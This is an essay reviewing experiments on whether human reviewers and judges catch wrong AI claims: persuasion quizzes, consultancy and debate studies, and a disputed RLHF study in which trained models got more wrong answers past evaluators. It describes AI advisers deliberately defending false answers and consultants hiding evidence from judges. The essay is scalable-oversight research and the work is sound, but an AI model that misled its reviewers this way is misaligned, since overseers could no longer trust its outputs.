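Like discussion on r/ChangeMyView, code review on an open-source project happens in writing and in public, where other people can object and participants have reputations to protect.

Reviewers have different incentives from forum posters, though, because a project rewards them for catching errors and the forum rewards posters for changing their minds. Unlike a poster, who starts with a firm opinion and asks strangers to attack it, a reviewer may start with no opinion about the fix. She can also run the code. A delta rate of 18% among people who asked for counterarguments is therefore weak evidence of how often an engineer would approve a broken fix.

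The field method would transfer better than the result. When engineers start using a coding agent, their company could ask them to agree that the review tool will sometimes hide the agent's explanation over the next six months. The tool would then hide it for a random half of the changes. Engineers would see that an explanation was missing, but after a few weeks this would be routine, and they would be making real decisions in their normal work. A second team would test every approved change thoroughly before release, both to establish which changes were faulty and to catch the faults. Nobody would need to plant a bug, because the agent would make its own mistakes.

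The drawback is that a good agent makes few wrong fixes. If 5 in 100 fixes are wrong, 2,000 reviews would cover only about 100 wrong fixes, 50 with an explanation and 50 without. If the explanations raised false acceptance from 20% to 35%, the difference would be about 1.7 standard errors, and the company could easily mistake it for chance.

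## Persuasion on questions with a known correct answer

Waiting for a coding agent to make its own mistakes is slow. A researcher can get as many wrong claims as she needs by choosing questions with known answers and telling the AI which answer to argue for. For each question, a computer decides at random whether the AI will defend the right answer or a wrong one, without telling the participant. She talks with the AI and then gives her final answer. How often she sides with it when it is right and when it is wrong gives her true and false acceptance rates. (Researchers who study debate call this setup a consultancy, because the AI has no opponent.)

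Randomly assigning the side the AI argues also gives its right and wrong claims about the same mix of easy and hard questions. If the AI chose its own side, its wrong claims would cluster on hard questions, where participants are least likely to notice a mistake.

Several teams have scored people's decisions after an AI tried to mislead them. In 2024, for example, Anthropic tested whether an AI could sabotage people's business decisions.

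### A quiz with money on both sides

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,242 people recruited online. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Among the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model.

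Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the assigned answer. Many earlier comparisons of humans and AI didn't give participants such incentives. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful". The rules banned web searches and AI tools.

| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
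|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead was 3.5 points for right answers (95% interval 0.8 to 6.1) and 10.3 points for wrong ones (5.9 to 14.8).

The people who worked alone got 70.2% of questions right. Each question had only two options, so they chose the wrong answer 29.8% of the time without hearing any argument for it. These two rates are the baselines for calculating how much persuasion raised acceptance of right and wrong answers.

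| | Right answers accepted | Change | Wrong answers accepted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | – | 29.8% | – |
| With Claude | 82.4% | +12.2 | 44.9% | +15.1 |
| With a human | 78.0% | +7.8 | 37.6% | +7.8 |

The acceptance rates in the two tables should match, but true acceptance is six or seven points lower in the second table, which comes from the researchers' analysis of accuracy. The two analyses may have weighted or scored the questions differently. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is similar in both tables.

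When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people gave about 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions than they would have alone. Some of that increase may come from people trusting Claude's answer rather than being persuaded by its arguments. The study can't separate the two because no group saw the answer without arguments. As Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to improve, so the difference between +15.1 for wrong answers and +12.2 for correct ones isn't good evidence that Claude was better at misleading people than at informing them.

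Whether such an adviser helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. If these rates held for any mixture of right and wrong claims, quiz takers would have done better with Claude than alone as long as it argued for the wrong answer less than about 45% of the time. An engineer would need Claude to be wrong less often, because accepting a bad fix usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. If it did ten times as much harm, the same calculation would require Claude to be wrong less than about 7% of the time.

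### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Claude raised both acceptance rates more than the human persuaders did. It might have made people more willing to agree with anything, or changed how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates these possibilities.

The theory assumes that each claim leaves a person with some impression of how convincing it is. Right claims seem more convincing on average, but the impressions vary, so the two kinds overlap. The person accepts any claim that seems convincing enough to pass her threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression of a right claim and that of a wrong one. Acceptance bias, written c, describes where she sets her threshold:

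d′ = z(true acceptance) − z(false acceptance)

c = −[z(true acceptance) + z(false acceptance)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means she accepts right and wrong claims equally often. A negative c means she leans toward accepting claims, and a positive c toward rejecting them.

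For Claude, z(0.886) = 1.206 and z(0.457) = −0.108, so d′ = 1.206 + 0.108 = 1.31 and c = −(1.206 − 0.108) ÷ 2 = −0.55.

| Persuader | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Human | 1.42 | −0.33 |

Most of Claude's advantage was therefore acceptance bias. If people had discriminated as well with Claude as with a human and only their threshold had differed, they would have accepted 43.7% of its wrong answers. That accounts for about 8 of the 10 points by which Claude beat the humans at misleading people. The remaining two come from slightly worse discrimination, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations gives a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.27 for the gap in d′, and 0.13 to 0.30 for the gap in c. (It treats true and false acceptance as independent.)

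Average d′ was 1.06 both for people who worked alone and for those who talked to Claude, and 1.09 for those who talked to a human. On these averages, several messages of argument per question left people about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as they had been without help, although they agreed more.

This didn't hold as well in a follow-up experiment that used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with finance and conspiracy questions. People who worked alone had a d′ of 1.37, compared with 1.17 for those who talked to DeepSeek. So an AI that argues equally often for right and wrong answers may also make people somewhat worse at telling them apart.

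Claude's writing style may help explain the bias. It wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more heavily. Agreement was higher in conversations with more of these words, and in the researchers' statistical model they accounted for part of Claude's lead. An AI can sound just as certain about a wrong answer as about a right one, so if such wording persuades people, it would raise both acceptance rates. But the researchers did not randomize the wording, and other features of Claude's writing that accompanied those words could be responsible.

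All these values of d′ and c come from group averages, and averaging can distort them. Suppose two reviewers both have a d′ of 2. One accepts 98% of right claims and 50% of wrong ones, while the other accepts 50% of right claims and 2% of wrong ones. Their average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only about 1.3. If people differ more in how readily they agree with an AI than in how readily they agree with a human, averaging could create a difference in d′ that no individual shows.

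Calculating d′ for each person wouldn't work well here, because each quiz taker saw only about five right and five wrong claims. About a third of Claude's partners answered every truthfully argued question correctly, so calculating their d′ would require z(1), which is infinite. A better analysis would fit one statistical model to every answer, with separate terms for people and questions. It could also test whether the pattern holds for trivia, illusions and forecasts separately.

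### Experience with a misleading adviser

Quiz takers got better at telling Claude's wrong answers from its right ones as the quiz went on. Their acceptance of its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, or roughly 14 points from the first question to the tenth, while their acceptance of its right answers barely changed. DeepSeek lost influence in a similar way, but the human persuaders didn't.

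Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the AI after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it went along with Claude 72.6% of the time before that experience and 60.5% of the time afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't vary how much people learned about their own mistakes.

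In the third of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, students had five conversations with an AI adviser that was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The other three experiments followed the same plan, with some changes. The first two added an adviser that was right half the time, and their last question was one the student had felt unsure of. The fourth used an online sample instead of students and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the last question, where it always disagreed with them.

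| Experiment | Learned the correct answers | Confidence in own last answer | AI had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Low | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | Low | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | High | 67% | – | 21% |
| Third | No | High | 38% | – | 48% |
| Fourth | Yes | High | 90% | 55% | – |

(In the third experiment the AI's last answer was always wrong, and in the others it was wrong about half the time.)

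People adjusted to the AI's record only when they received feedback, and even then only partly. In the first experiment, students who had just seen the AI fail four times still switched to its answer 61% of the time when they were unsure of their own. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Feedback can also increase false acceptance. When the adviser in the third experiment had been right four times, 67% of students who knew this accepted its wrong last answer, compared with 38% of students who had received no feedback. The groups had only about 50 students each, but the gap is roughly three standard errors. Trusting an adviser with a good record is reasonable, but an engineer who has seen test results confirm an agent's fixes for weeks may be especially likely to accept its next bad one.

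The evidence that a good record raises trust above its starting level is weaker. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time on the first question, before it had any record, and 90% on the last question, after four right answers. That increase could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in an AI and lose it when they see it fail. The increase is larger, from 74% to 90%, when the baseline is first questions on which the AI was equally likely to be right or wrong, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance.

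The students' opinions of the AI didn't match what they did. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong AI 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most of them followed it on the last question. In the second, even without feedback, they could tell that the always-right AI had made fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three about equally.

Students were also poor at telling why the AI had been wrong. It had been instructed to argue for wrong answers, but they rated it about as likely to have made errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. An engineer who mistakes an agent's deliberate deception for ordinary error might reject the bad fix but keep using the agent.

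### When the truth has an advantage

Jones and colleagues expected true claims to be more persuasive than false ones, which would make oversight easier, but they found only limited support for this. On the last question of the first experiment, the AI persuaded people slightly more often when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%), but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then combined data from the first and last questions of all four experiments, where the AI's record couldn't explain any difference. In the 677 conversations where the AI disagreed with the participant, it won 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong.

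This gap was larger when people had been more confident in their own answer. The fitted model predicts a gap of about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. The gap widens because, over that range, the predicted chance of giving in falls from 82% to 60% for people who had started out right, but only from 83% to 77% for people who had started out wrong. People who were confidently right may have known something that a false argument had to contradict.

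This supports having an engineer form her own view of a fix before she reads the agent's explanation. But that would help only if her view is both confident and correct. The questions in these experiments were deliberately tricky, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An engineer looking at unfamiliar code may not be confident, and the truth had almost no advantage when people's confidence was low.

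The gap also appeared only when people conversed with the AI, not when it gave a bare hint. So discussion seems to give people some information about whether a claim is true, even though it also makes them accept more false claims.

Part of truth's advantage may come from AI models that didn't follow their instructions. Models told to defend a false answer conceded in 8% of conversations, compared with one conversation out of 1,467 for those defending a true answer. In one puzzle, the AI had to claim that a sourdough starter that doubles every day reached half its ten-day size on day five. This was almost impossible to defend, and the AI conceded in 54% of those conversations. Excluding all conversations with concessions made truth's overall advantage slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = .053), although its link with confidence remained.

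GPT-5, the newer model in the fourth experiment, never conceded in 702 conversations, though the researchers had by then dropped the puzzles that produced the most concessions. On the last question, it persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The human advisers persuaded people 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. Being right therefore seems to make less difference to how often AI persuades people, but the difference between the two gaps (15 and 32 percentage points) could be due to chance.

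Another problem with assigning answers to an AI is that the true answer is usually the one it would have given anyway. The AI might argue better for answers it would have given anyway, so the truth might have no advantage in areas where the model is mistaken. Human advisers provide a partial check, because they were about as successful at arguing for the truth when they had first answered the question wrongly (57%) as when they had answered it correctly (55%).

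### Training that rewards convincing answers

In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI which answer to defend. In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether training on a stand-in for human approval could make models misleading without that instruction.

Besides the programming task, the researchers ran two versions of a reading task. They recruited 35 people through the freelance site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Each person had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and could read both the passage and the AI's argument. In one version, the AI's training signal came from a model that imitated human judgments on the same kind of task. In the other, it came from a model of people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

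| Task and training signal | False acceptance before | After | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Evaluators seem to have become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, which differs from the acceptance bias in the quiz. In the programming task, they approved 14.3 more programs per hundred after training and made 14.4 more mistakes per hundred. Since the share of correct programs barely changed, almost all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. By the same arithmetic, approvals of right answers in the reading task seem to have risen by about one per hundred with general preferences and fallen by about five with judgments on the same task. This is more worrying than a general readiness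 to agree, because a company can respond to that readiness by asking reviewers to be stricter, but stricter reviewers would still struggle to tell these outputs apart.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it had cut the reading passages to a small fraction of their length. They estimate that in about 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model that scored the answers wasn't given the passage. The AI could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98% of questions.

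They then repeated the general-preferences version of the reading task with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training score rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but other details of the setup also mattered.

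The critics found that the training code had similarly shortened about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task. It also limited the length of the AI's programs, which might have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect on programming.

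That version also includes a reply in which the original team argues that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the passage from the scoring model imitates human judges who don't have time to check long texts. The team maintains that the misleading behavior was unintended, but accepts that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

I think the critics are right that the reading results are weak evidence of how often normal training produces misleading models, since a developer who noticed that the AI couldn't see most of the passage would treat it as a bug. But the critique doesn't undermine the finding about the evaluators, who had the full passage and still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that part of the experiment, and nobody seems to have tested whether people still accept more wrong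 answers after the training problems are fixed. So far, the results show that models can learn to get wrong work past human checkers when training rewards appearing right and the model has little chance of being right.

### How close these tests come to oversight

These experiments count how often persuasion leads someone to accept a wrong claim, which is the right outcome to measure for oversight. Policy sliders, petitions and deltas do not measure this.

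The biggest difference between these experiments and real oversight is the participants. Except for the programming students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, they judged questions outside their specialties. Jones and colleagues asked people to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. This isn't strong evidence about professionals, since only 3% of the ratings were "advanced" and all were self-reported. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

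Conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues were also short, averaging 1.2 minutes, although students could have taken five. The students had no money at stake, which may be one reason they gave in so often. Quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues did have money at stake, but they also had different questions and AI models, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the money mattered.

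Short conversations and a ban on looking things up probably make false acceptance higher than it would be in a careful code review. But participants also knew that their adviser might be wrong, and it was wrong far more often than a good coding agent would be, both of which may make false acceptance lower. An engineer who sees one bad fix in fifty may stop looking for them. Because these differences push in opposite directions, neither 45.7% nor any other figure here should be treated as an upper or lower limit on the engineer's rate.

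Being able to test an answer doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes in judging it. The programming students could run and test the code. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original (about 558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. An engineer with a full day and a large set of existing tests might have caught most of the faulty programs. Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same ten-minute limit, so we can't tell from their results how much extra time would help.

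## Debates scored by human judges

Unlike those tests, debates give the AI an opponent. Researchers have used debates to measure two things. In a contest debate, raters decide who argued better. In an oversight debate, two AIs defend opposing answers to a question with a known answer, and researchers record whether a judge picks the right one.

### What a contest win measures

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate lasted six turns and followed the Oxford style, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Five raters judged each anonymized debate, choosing a winner and scoring 11 qualities from 0 to 100.

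The model won 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, a win rate of 51.2%, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval for the win rate would be about 47% to 56%. The real uncertainty is larger because raters of the same debate read the same arguments. If the raters of each debate had always agreed, the interval would be about 41% to 61%.

This win rate measures which side's performance raters preferred. A rater can think that one side argued better without believing its conclusion, and a skilled debater can win while defending the weaker position. The result also depends on the opponent, since two equally skilled debaters would split their matches evenly whether they were good or bad. Llama generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but only equaled them on most measures of substance,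 including evidence and originality.

Raters' opinions tended to move toward the side they had named as the winner, whether that side was human or AI. This suggests that the verdicts were related to persuasion, although a rater who came to agree with one side for any reason might then have called it the winner. The even record in these debates doesn't conflict with AI's lead over elite debaters in one-to-one chats, because researchers there used newer models and measured attitude shift. Nobody scored the raters' conclusions as right or wrong, so these contests can't show whether an AI that performs well would get a broken fix approved.

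### How an oversight debate works

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that an AI has little to gain from a false claim if an equally capable opponent can refute it in front of the judge. On this reasoning, training AIs to win such debates should reward honesty, as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie.

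*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with AI debaters. Each debate was about a question on a science-fiction story, with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of the same model could read the whole story, but the judge couldn't. The researchers assigned each copy a different answer and told it to convince the judge.

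The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the arguments from earlier rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. After the last round, the judge chose an answer and stated her confidence in it.

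For comparison, the researchers also ran consultancies, in which the judge could question a single AI consultant. The consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. It could write 300 words per round, so judges had about as much to read as in a debate.

These experiments produce two main measures. A debater's win rate is the share of verdicts in its favor, averaged over both answers so that the debater doesn't benefit from being assigned the easier one. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, so unlike win rate, it requires ground truth.

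In a consultancy, both measures come from the same two acceptance rates:

win rate = ½ × (true acceptance + false acceptance)

judge accuracy = ½ × (true acceptance + 1 − false acceptance)

A consultant that gets more wrong answers accepted therefore has a higher win rate and a less accurate judge.

### Accuracy with a hidden text

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, selected for their agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations. They collected 953 human verdicts in the final test. They also used language models as judges.

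| What the judge had | Human accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The full story | About 89% or more | 92.5% |

(The last human figure comes from earlier readers of similar questions. The researchers didn't test it themselves.)

After watching a debate, human judges could answer questions about a story they had not read almost as accurately as people who had read it. Letting the judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference. Accuracy rose to 94% when the researchers counted only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, which covered 65% of the questions. An overseer could similarly use her own confidence to decide which cases need a second look.

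Consultancy also helped these human judges, even though the consultant was wrong half the time. This makes sense because a judge who starts out knowing almost nothing can learn a lot from a few genuine quotations, even if a dishonest consultant picked them.

That also makes the 28-point gain from debate hard to interpret. The comparison judges saw only the question, without arguments or quotations, so the gain combines the effect of the arguments with the effect of seeing parts of the story. Earlier experiments with human-written arguments separated these two effects.

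In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds with a story. Sometimes they also saw quotations supporting each answer, either alone or with an argument for each side. The quotations improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

One explanation was that the two sides never replied to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by the same team, therefore added counterarguments. Its 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment. With only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw arguments and counterarguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong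 20.7% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers increased the reward for abstaining, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

These null results are compatible with the gains in the hidden-text experiment, because judges who could search the story themselves had less need of a debater to find evidence. The experiments also differed in their writers, judges and number of rounds, so we can't tell how much access to the text mattered.

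Michael and colleagues hid the text again and used stronger human debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The comparison wasn't fully controlled, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancies only in June. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

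### Judges who already hold an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had almost no basis for a view before the debate, whereas an engineer who reviews a fix usually knows something about the code and may already have one. More recent studies have used real-world claims that people already have beliefs about.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 Americans to judge claims about COVID-19, for example, that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were skeptical of those views. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

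A judge first marked a claim true or false. Either two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, or a single copy argued for one verdict, which was right about half the time. In both setups, the AI could cite reference sources and the judge could ask questions. The judge then marked the claim again.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after |
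|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and skeptics. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points in the mainstream group and 5 among skeptics, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13 for the interaction). Selection may also have biased the comparison. Based on the reported numbers of sessions per person, about 68 people judged consultancies but only about 51 judged debates, and those who judged both may have been more careful. This is less worrying because the starting accuracies were similar.

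Consultancy hardly changed accuracy overall, which might suggest that the consultant had little influence. The published breakdown of the 448 sessions shows the opposite:

| | Agreed with the consultant's verdict before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant was wrong (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

True acceptance rose by 22 points and false acceptance by about 23, so the benefit and harm nearly canceled out. In signal detection terms, nearly all of the change was acceptance bias. The comparison is within the same people, without a control group that simply answered twice, but the debates showed no similar change. This is the study's most useful result for our engineer, and measuring accuracy alone would have missed it.

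Consultancy also left judges with worse-calibrated confidence than debate did. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. If we read their confidence ratings as probabilities, they would have done better after consultancy by always answering 50%, which scores 0.25.

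*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a larger group of experiments with 507 human judgments. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with no hidden text. Each participant judged only one case, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

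Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (92 judges, p = .028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy (80 judges), a change that could be due to chance. This is weaker evidence for debate than it first appears, because the samples were small and the debate group happened to start ten points lower. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher than the consultancy group's, a gap of only 1.2 standard errors. Some of the debate group's improvement may only reflect its unusually low starting accuracy.

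People in two other conditions also read a debate and answered alone before discussing it with others. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of about 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate than 16. It is close to the seven-point gain in the COVID-19 study, which used different topics and a different model.

Carro and colleagues also combined individual judges' verdicts into group votes. When they gave more confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, as people in the human discussion groups were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after talking about it. This is a modest argument for a company with several reviewers to collect their decisions separately before any discussion. However, the group votes reuse answers from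 the other conditions, so they aren't independent evidence.

### Persuasiveness with and without an opponent

A more persuasive AI can make a judge more or less accurate, depending on whether anyone argues back. The consultancy formulas show how it can reduce accuracy. If a judge accepts 80% of a consultant's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the consultant's win rate is 55% and the judge's accuracy is 75%. If a more persuasive consultant gets 90% and 60% accepted, its win rate rises to 75%, but the judge's accuracy falls to 65%. If a consultant always won, the judge's accuracy would be 50%, the same as chance.

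In a debate between two copies of a model, one copy's gain is the other's loss. Accuracy depends only on how much better the model argues for right answers than for wrong ones. Khan and colleagues expressed this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If R is the model's rating when it defends the right answer and W is its rating when it defends the wrong one, then:

judge accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((W − R) ÷ 400))

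If the debater arguing for the right answer has an Elo rating of 1,100 and the opponent has 1,000, the judge is right 64% of the time. Adding 100 points to both ratings leaves the judge's accuracy unchanged. If extra skill instead adds 200 points to the truthful debater's rating and 100 to the opponent's, accuracy rises to 76%. If it adds 100 to the truthful debater's and 200 to the opponent's, accuracy drops to 50%. Having an opponent therefore doesn't guarantee that more persuasive debaters will make the judge more accurate. Accuracy improves only if the truthful side gains more from the extra skill.

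Khan and colleagues tested how persuasiveness affects judges' accuracy by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having another model choose the most persuasive. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer, and judges were more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other. Selecting consultants' arguments in the same way made wrong answers relatively more persuasive, and accuracy fell. But the judges in these comparisons were language models. The experiment with human judges compared debate with consultancy and didn't vary how persuasive the AIs were.

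Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debates and consultancies suggest why an opponent matters. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the consultant had kept the relevant evidence from the judge. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. With more skill, consultants would presumably hide evidence better, but honest debaters would be more likely to find it.

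Later work supports this only in part. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, again with models as judges. Arguing for the truth was often easier, but on tasks without a text hidden from the judge, this advantage didn't clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. Stronger debaters raised the judges' accuracy only slightly.

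Persuasive consultants don't always make judges less accurate either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes models that were trained to win, rather than models whose best arguments were picked by another model. Judge accuracy grew with debater skill, but in a version where each side made only one argument, it also grew with consultant skill. In that version, the judge sees two consultants arguing for opposite answers in the same format as a debate. Models trained for debate still led to more accurate verdicts, which suggests that training against an opponent had changed what they learned to write.

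A persuasion score for a single speaker therefore isn't enough to determine how risky a model is. Estimating that risk requires the false acceptance rate under the arrangement the company will actually use, which may or may not include another capable system that can object.

### The adviser that chooses its own answer

Most code review has no opposing AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. But consultancy experiments make the model argue for a wrong answer half the time, while an ordinary coding agent defends its own best attempt at a fix.

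Michael and colleagues chose the even split to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which people can't tell true outputs from false ones and the AI learns to sound truthful. The split also makes debate look better compared with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a form of consultancy that doesn't force the adviser to defend falsehoods.

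Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the consultant's assigned answer was the one it would have chosen anyway. The consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type. Model judges were about equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught many more of the consultant's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers.

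If bad fixes are rare, an AI critic might mostly delay good ones, though an engineer might still want one where a single bad fix would be very damaging. However, these results come from model judges, and when a model chooses its own answer, it tends to be wrong on harder questions.

### What hiding the text leaves out

Researchers hide the text from judges to study how people could supervise an AI far more capable than themselves, since no such AI was available to test. A judge who can't read the story represents a person who can't follow the AI's reasoning. This method lets ordinary people take part and uses questions with certain answers. However, the judges could understand the story if they read it, while a person supervising a far more capable AI may be unable to understand its reasoning even with full access to it.

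A quotation can often supply a fact the judge lacks. If the question is why a character left home, the right paragraph may settle it, and the judge needs no special skill to recognize that. The engineer already has the code, but she might miss a bug that appears only when two processes run in a certain order, and quoting the relevant lines won't necessarily help her see it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat unaided judgment when the debaters had information the judge lacked (except with the weakest judge), but gave little or no advantage when they all had the same information. The 88% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to her situation.

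Carro and colleagues used unfamiliar topics, which comes closer to real oversight because the judge lacks knowledge rather than access to a document. But those judges were still members of the public, and, as in the other studies, their lack of expertise was part of the design. None of these experiments can show how professional skill, such as knowing which questions to ask and where AI systems usually fail, would affect false acceptance.

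Tools also change the task. In software, the equivalent of a verified quotation is a test that the engineer can run herself. An opposing AI could supply an input that it says will crash the program, and she could check this in seconds without deciding which AI argued better. This might make debate work better for code than for COVID-19 claims. But the opponent may fail to find a crashing input even if one exists, and there is no equally quick way to prove that a correct fix works for every input. Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to depend on evidence that judges can verify, and warn that without it a dishonest debater could invent a consistent story.

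Experiments should also include a condition in which judges inspect the evidence directly. In tests by Kenton and colleagues, every model judge did best when it read the source article itself, outperforming even debate. A company that used an AI to argue against its coding agent might benefit more from giving reviewers another half hour with the code, but an experiment that compared debate only with consultancy would not show this.

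### Why model judges need checking against people

Many of these results come from model judges, because researchers can collect millions of verdicts from them cheaply. In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o with no assigned personality reached the correct verdict in 69.8% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges, but the model and the humans agreed only 67.9% of the time. Two independent judges who were each right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time, so the model was a rather poor guide to which arguments would mislead a person. In consultancies, it agreed with the humans 52.2% of the time, barely more than chance.

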